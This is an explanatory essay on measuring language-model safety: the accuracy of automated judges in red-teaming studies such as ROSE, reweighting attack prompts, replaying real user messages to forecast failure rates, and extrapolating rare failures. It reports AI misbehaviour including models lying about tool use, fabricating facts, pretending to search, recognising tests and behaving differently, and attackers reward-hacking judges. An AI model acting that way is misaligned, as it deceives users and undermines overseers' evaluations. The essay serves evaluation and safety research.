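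People found 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts give the reverse. A later sample with equal numbers of both kinds has only 2,746 answers, which also supports the counts. So the judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged in this collection.

The researchers gave the balanced sample to four other judges, including HarmBench's own classifier and a version of Llama Guard. These judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. The test is hard because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But an ASR counts only flagged answers, so whether it is correct depends on these cases.

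One of the attacks, like ROSE, uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48 for the answers to this attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so JailJudge did slightly worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.64 for a related attack that doesn't use a judge's score. Both figures come from one judge and one target, but reward hacking would be expected to cause a difference in this direction.

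The audit didn't test GPT-4o as a judge, and most of its attacks were unlike ROSE's everyday stories. Smaller checks in other studies suggest that judges often do better than the audit found. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge whether an agent's memory had made its answer unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that take spoken input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studied how models' safety varies with language and with references to time.

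| What the judge assessed | Answers checked by people | Agreement | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers missed | Unsafe, by the judge | Unsafe, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with memory | 855 | 90.6% | 80 | 0 | 18.8% | 9.5% |
| Models with spoken input | 500 | 90.8% | 43 | 3 | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| Language and time | 270 | 86.7% | 10 | 26 | about 66% | about 72% |

In the first row, the judge's labels matched a person's on more than 90% of answers, but the resulting violation rate was twice the real one. Violations were rare, so wrongly flagging a modest share of the many safe answers produced as many false violations as there were real ones. ROSE's judge has a lower agreement figure, which measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

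The last row shows that judges can also be too lenient. In that study they missed subtle forms of harm, so its ASR is too low. Human labels for the same experiment are needed to determine the direction of a judge's error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This ignores harmful answers that the judge misses. The precision is 81% for the models with spoken input and 50% for the agents with memory, which would reduce ROSE's 50.3% to about 41% and 25% respectively. Nobody knows the precision for ROSE, and it could be higher than either. If it is around 80%, people could estimate it to within about four percentage points by labelling 400 of ROSE's flagged answers.

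### When two success rates can be compared

A judge's errors would matter less if they affected every method and target equally. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they don't. If α is the true success rate, the measured one is on average

ASR = (share of unsafe answers flagged) × α + (share of safe answers flagged) × (1 − α)

They give an example with two systems that both fail on 50% of attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge flags 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe answers from the first system, its measured failure rate is 46%. If the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe answers from the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second system then looks much less safe, although both fail equally often.

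Several features of ROSE's experiment could produce such differences. Closed targets could write up to 200 tokens and open ones only 100, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates vary with answer length. They also cite evidence that models favour their own output when judging, and GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the targets. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning repeatedly wrote stories about hackers, so if the judge wrongly flags crime fiction, that attacker's 88.2% may be more inflated than ROSE's 50.3%.

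In another respect the experiment is fairer than many, because ROSE and its rivals all contributed the same number of prompts and each prompt got one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for its rival, although the first had 392 chances per request and the second had one. When they repeated unaltered requests from another study 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model, set to choose its words very randomly, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

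Some test prompts may also not ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political prompts from an earlier benchmark and found that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. One of ROSE's published prompts is the beginning of an advertisement for a tea blend for escorts, which a model could finish without hurting anyone. This problem is harder to control when an attacker generates its own goals, because nobody has reviewed them in advance.

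They recommend that researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each combination of target and attack method. ROSE has seven targets and nine methods, so this would require 63 small samples of human labels.

### The later version and its five judges

No independent replication of ROSE appears to have been published. The closest is the same group's later version, *RedTopic*, which changes the judging. GPT-4o-mini provides the reward during training, and five judges vote on the final result: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-max, two open safety classifiers and OpenAI's moderation service.

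On GPT-4o, the older attackers did about as well as before, with DiveR-CT going from 82.6% to about 80% and CALM from 86.6% to about 83%. The group's own method fell from 39.3% to 23.6%. The panel may have rejected many answers that a single judge had accepted, perhaps because harm in an everyday setting is milder and more debatable than an assassin's plans. But the training judge had also changed, and success now also required a readable result. Results varied so much between runs that chance may account for part of the drop.

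A panel of five judges is better than a single judge that was also used to train the attacker, though one of the five was still used in that training. A majority vote helps more when the judges make different mistakes. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models on sound and images, the majority of five judges matched the majority of three people on 92.2% of 500 answers. That benchmark uses fixed prompts, so no attacker had been trained against its judges.

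The audit with 6,642 labels gives less reason to trust panels. Its judges sometimes disagreed with people even when they were almost unanimous, and when three of them were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. RedTopic's attacker trained against one of the five judges, and neither study shows how well the tricks it learned would work on the other four.

### ROSEset

Ding and colleagues also collected more than 36,000 of their attacker's prompts in a dataset called ROSEset, so that testers can use them without training an attacker. They tested ROSEset on the four closed models and report that it beats the older lists on ASR, every diversity measure and F1.

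The values on the paper's chart don't fully support this. ROSEset has the highest combined scores on all four models, but not always the highest success rate. Dividing its combined scores by its plain ones gives success rates of about 71% on Qwen-turbo, 70% on GPT-4o, 47% on Gemini and 70% on DeepSeek-R1. The first Wild-Jailbreak set did better on Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, with 84.7% and 78.6%. Latent-Jailbreak also had a higher topic score than ROSEset on DeepSeek-R1, 12.31 against about 8.4.

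Its 70% on GPT-4o is well above the 39.3% the attacker achieved when trained against that model. The researchers probably kept mainly prompts that had already worked, although the paper doesn't describe the selection. If so, the 70% measures how well they chose and is a poor estimate of how often a new prompt of this kind would succeed.

ROSEset is a fixed-prompt benchmark, so it will become outdated like any other. Its prompts reflect the weaknesses of models from 2024 and early 2025 and the preferences of the judge that rewarded them. A low score from a newer model would show that these attacks don't work on it, but a tester would have to retrain the attacker to find ones that do.

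## From attack success to the rate of failure in use

ROSE's attacker provoked unsafe answers from GPT-4o with 39.3% of its prompts. This attack success rate is an average over prompts that the attacker chose to write, so it isn't the share of users' messages that GPT-4o answers unsafely. To estimate the failure rate in use, a tester has to weight those prompts by how often users send them, or test the model on users' own messages.

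### Reweighting the attacker's prompts

For a prompt x, let f(x) be the probability that the target model answers it unsafely, p_attack(x) the attacker's probability of writing it, and p_user(x) its share of users' messages. Both rates are then averages over the attacker's prompts:

attack success rate = average of f(x)

failure rate in use = average of f(x) × p_user(x) / p_attack(x)

If users send a prompt a tenth as often as the attacker writes it, each failure on that prompt counts as a tenth of a failure. This is importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same weighting to the answers to a single request instead of to prompts. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving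 it, divided by the unsafe version's. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose one message in a million to the library's chatbot comes from a visitor who pretends to be a librarian and asks what a neighbour has borrowed, and the model reveals it half of the time. One message in 100 is a complaint about a fine, and the model responds to 0.1% of these complaints with an insult. The attacker mostly writes prompts of the first kind, because they succeed more often.

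| | Pretending to be a librarian | Complaining about a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacker's prompts | 90% | 10% |
| Share of visitors' messages | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weight | 0.0000011 | 0.1 |
| Failures per million messages | 0.5 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 45%, almost entirely from leaks. In use, the model fails 10.5 times per million messages, almost entirely through insults.

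The library could get this estimate from its attacker only by luck, because an attacker trained to succeed writes few of the prompts that matter most for the estimate. A run of 10,240 prompts, as in ROSE, would contain about 1,024 complaints and therefore about one insult. There would be no insults 36% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.5 failures per million. If there were two insults, it would be about 20 per million.

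The formula also requires the tester to know both frequencies. The tester can compute the attacker's from its token probabilities, but can't estimate the users' by counting messages in a log, because users rarely send exactly the same long message twice. A language model tuned on users' messages, like the one behind Hu and colleagues' fidelity measure, could estimate p_user, but its errors multiply across tokens. If it overstates each token's probability by 10%, it overstates the probability of a 20-token message almost sevenfold.

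Counting messages by category is easier, but it assumes that the attacker's complaints are about as likely to cause a failure as visitors' complaints. That assumption is risky because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The other condition is coverage, which means the attacker must have some chance of writing every message that users send and the model fails on. ROSE's attacker stops after 40 tokens and writes only one message per attempt, so it can't reveal failures on long messages or on a second message after a refusal. Reweighting the attacker's messages can't account for these failures. Angell and colleagues guarantee coverage by mixing the original model's predictions into those of the unsafe version. A tester could similarly mix real messages into the attacker's prompts.

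### Why a rare failure can still matter

Weighting by frequency alone makes the leak look minor because it ignores severity. In this example, leaks do more total harm than insults if one leak is worse than 20 insults.

Frequencies can also change once people know about a weakness. A visitor who wants a neighbour's loan record may try different messages until one works, then post the trick online. If the trick works half the time and its share of messages rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, it will cause 50 leaks per million messages, even though the model hasn't changed. The frequency weights describe users' behaviour before the trick became known.

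Users can also get harmful answers by repeating a prompt that looks safe in a single test. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%.

An attacker model is useful for studying people who search for weaknesses if it searches roughly as they do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

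### Replaying real messages

A tester with access to logs can avoid the weights by resending users' own messages to the model. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes a replay of 150,454 inputs from two days of real use, in which only about 0.08% of the answers were harmful. The paper warns against projecting rates from its benchmarks, which contain many harmful prompts, onto real traffic.

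The replay compared a safety filter that checks both the input and the answer with one that checks only the answer. Dropping the input check led to about two more harmful answers and about 38 fewer mistaken blocks. Privacy rules prevented people from reading the messages, so these counts rely on an automatic grader. A difference of two answers is too small to trust without human review.

OpenAI uses a replay to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

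1. A program picks random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, which the company is thinking of releasing, writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader based on GPT-5 counts each known kind. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
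5. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest concern deception, such as inventing search results. The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed.

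The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on the models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the real rate of misuse could be higher than in the sample.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues registered their first blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the real rates. The abstract lists retrospective analyses of three earlier releases, but they check forecasts against real rates for only two of them, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 is the baseline for measuring the first change.

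They first tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For comparison, they also made predictions using OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real messages that had caused failures before. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content. The main result, 92% correct against 54% for the challenging prompts, counts only the 13 cases over the three releases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

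| Changes counted | Deployment Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| At least 1.5 times, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| At least 1.5 times, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the baseline's six errors were on extremism. No model failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the baseline predicted no change, and each of these predictions counted as wrong. This is a weakness of the baseline, but the remaining difference of nine against seven is small.

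The researchers also forecast the rates themselves and compared their forecasts with the simpler guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
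| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was about 21 times too low, so the old rate would have been a better guess.

Deployment Simulation's forecasts were closer than the old rates for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. On the registered score, the method was no better overall than repeating the old rates (p = 0.66). That score gives more weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so the forecast for fabricated facts worsened the method's score most, followed by the one for calculator hacking.

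After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the data for the comparisons, and correcting both made their method look worse. The p-value for its advantage over challenging prompts in forecasting rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users again in simulation. Because the messages were the same, any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the real conditions, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

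### Private logs and public conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when there are 10. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 1.75 times with private logs and 2.44 times with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The rates reported for GPT-5.4 are consistent with the two figures for private logs. The median error in these rates is about 1.5, and the geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about 1.75. Calculator hacking raises the ordinary average to 2.6.

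For the WildChat test, the candidate models answered the last message in each of 100,000 conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is useful for outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's logs, but many of its predictions are wrong.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five models. About 11 was the largest factor separating 95% of forecasts from the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which work through long tasks with tools. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly short exchanges without tools.

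They also tested 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the answers. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the library's new model leaks loan records in 2% of attempts that it treats as tests and 10% of all others. If it treats 99% of test prompts and 5% of real attempts as tests, its failure rate is about 2.1% in the test and 9.6% in use.

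There is evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, covers o3's reinforcement learning before its safety training. Over that period, in tests of whether the model would deceive or break rules, the share of responses in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that this kind of reasoning influenced how often the released model misbehaved. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer, because the model can guess wrongly which behaviour will earn a reward.

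Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognized when it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of tests, grading or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
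| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

For simulated conversations, the first figure was 5.1%, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Replaying real messages evidently removes most of the clues.

The traditional tests were easy to recognise as tests, since they included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. They didn't include prompts from attackers such as ROSE's. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real use and should contain fewer clues, so recognition probably doesn't explain why these prompts give less accurate forecasts. Two of the three measures rely on the model's written reasoning, so they miss any recognition it doesn't write down.

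### What a replay leaves out

A replay can find only failures that occur on the sampled messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Larger samples of old logs don't help forecast new kinds of misuse. If a new model is the first that can plan a burglary competently, the old logs will contain few serious requests for such plans, because the old model couldn't write useful ones. The method also simulates only one answer, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model's refusal. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but those forecasts were averages over ordinary traffic, in which persistent attackers are rare.

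Tools that change things outside the conversation are harder to replay. If the library's chatbot can renew loans, replaying last month's requests with real access would renew the books again, so the program has to imitate the catalogue as it was last month. In a test with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, another language model simulated the tools. It had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool use and read-only network services.

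A detector then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of it. Both the detector and the simulator were based on GPT-5.4, and a different detector might detect differences that this one missed.

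The evidence also comes from a company testing its own products. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grader's instructions and controls the logs, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. Registering the forecasts and the scoring rule in advance makes them harder to adjust once the results are known, and the corrections are a good sign, but outsiders still can't check the logs.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If it misses half of all failures in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. Human labels on a sample of flagged and unflagged answers would help correct this.

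### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues try to estimate how risky the worst prompts will be before any of them has caused a failure. They use a prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish a p of one in a million from a p of one in a thousand, but the difference matters once a model has millions of users.

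The method converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve the equation:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

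(The paper prints log n − b here, which doesn't follow from the line before.) The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same constant.

Suppose the library tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and the method assumes that it will keep falling at this rate:

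| Number of prompts, n | Leak probability that one prompt in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. The researchers made each forecast from at most 1,000 of these and checked it on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

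The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

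In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The method can also help a tester choose between attacker models. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap attacker with many attempts or an expensive one with fewer would find the riskier query. Their forecasts were correct 63% of the time, and 79% when the difference was more than a hundredfold.

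All of these forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Prompts from an attacker model can therefore be used to forecast results for more prompts from that attacker, but not for users' messages. The assumption also fails when people change their approach after a refusal, a case Jones and colleagues didn't study.

### When the worst prompts are of a new kind

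*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. The real curve may bend away from the straight line, or the riskiest kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the test. In one of the paper's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. A set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

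A further test of the method used WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Real users wrote these messages, so the underestimation isn't limited to artificial examples.

Their solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But without a safeguard, training could improve the forecast by making the model less safe. In one run, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk.

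A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of toxic WildChat messages and cut overall squared error to about a third. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

### Which method answers which question

Each method answers a different question, so a reassuring result means something different in each case.

| Question | Method | What a reassuring result supports |
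|---|---|---|
| Does a failure exist? | Trained attacker | This attacker found none in this many attempts |
| How often does it occur in use? | Replay of real messages | With none in 100,000 messages, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, if future messages resemble past ones |
| How likely is a failure on the worst prompt? | Forecast from the highest elicitation probabilities | The worst of n similar prompts will probably stay below the forecast, if the line holds |

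In the last row, the worst prompt is the one most likely to cause a failure, which may not be the most harmful one. The method would rank a prompt that leaks a novel's title 5% of the time above one that leaks a home address 1% of the time. To estimate the worst-case harm, the library would have to forecast each kind of leak separately and judge how serious it is.
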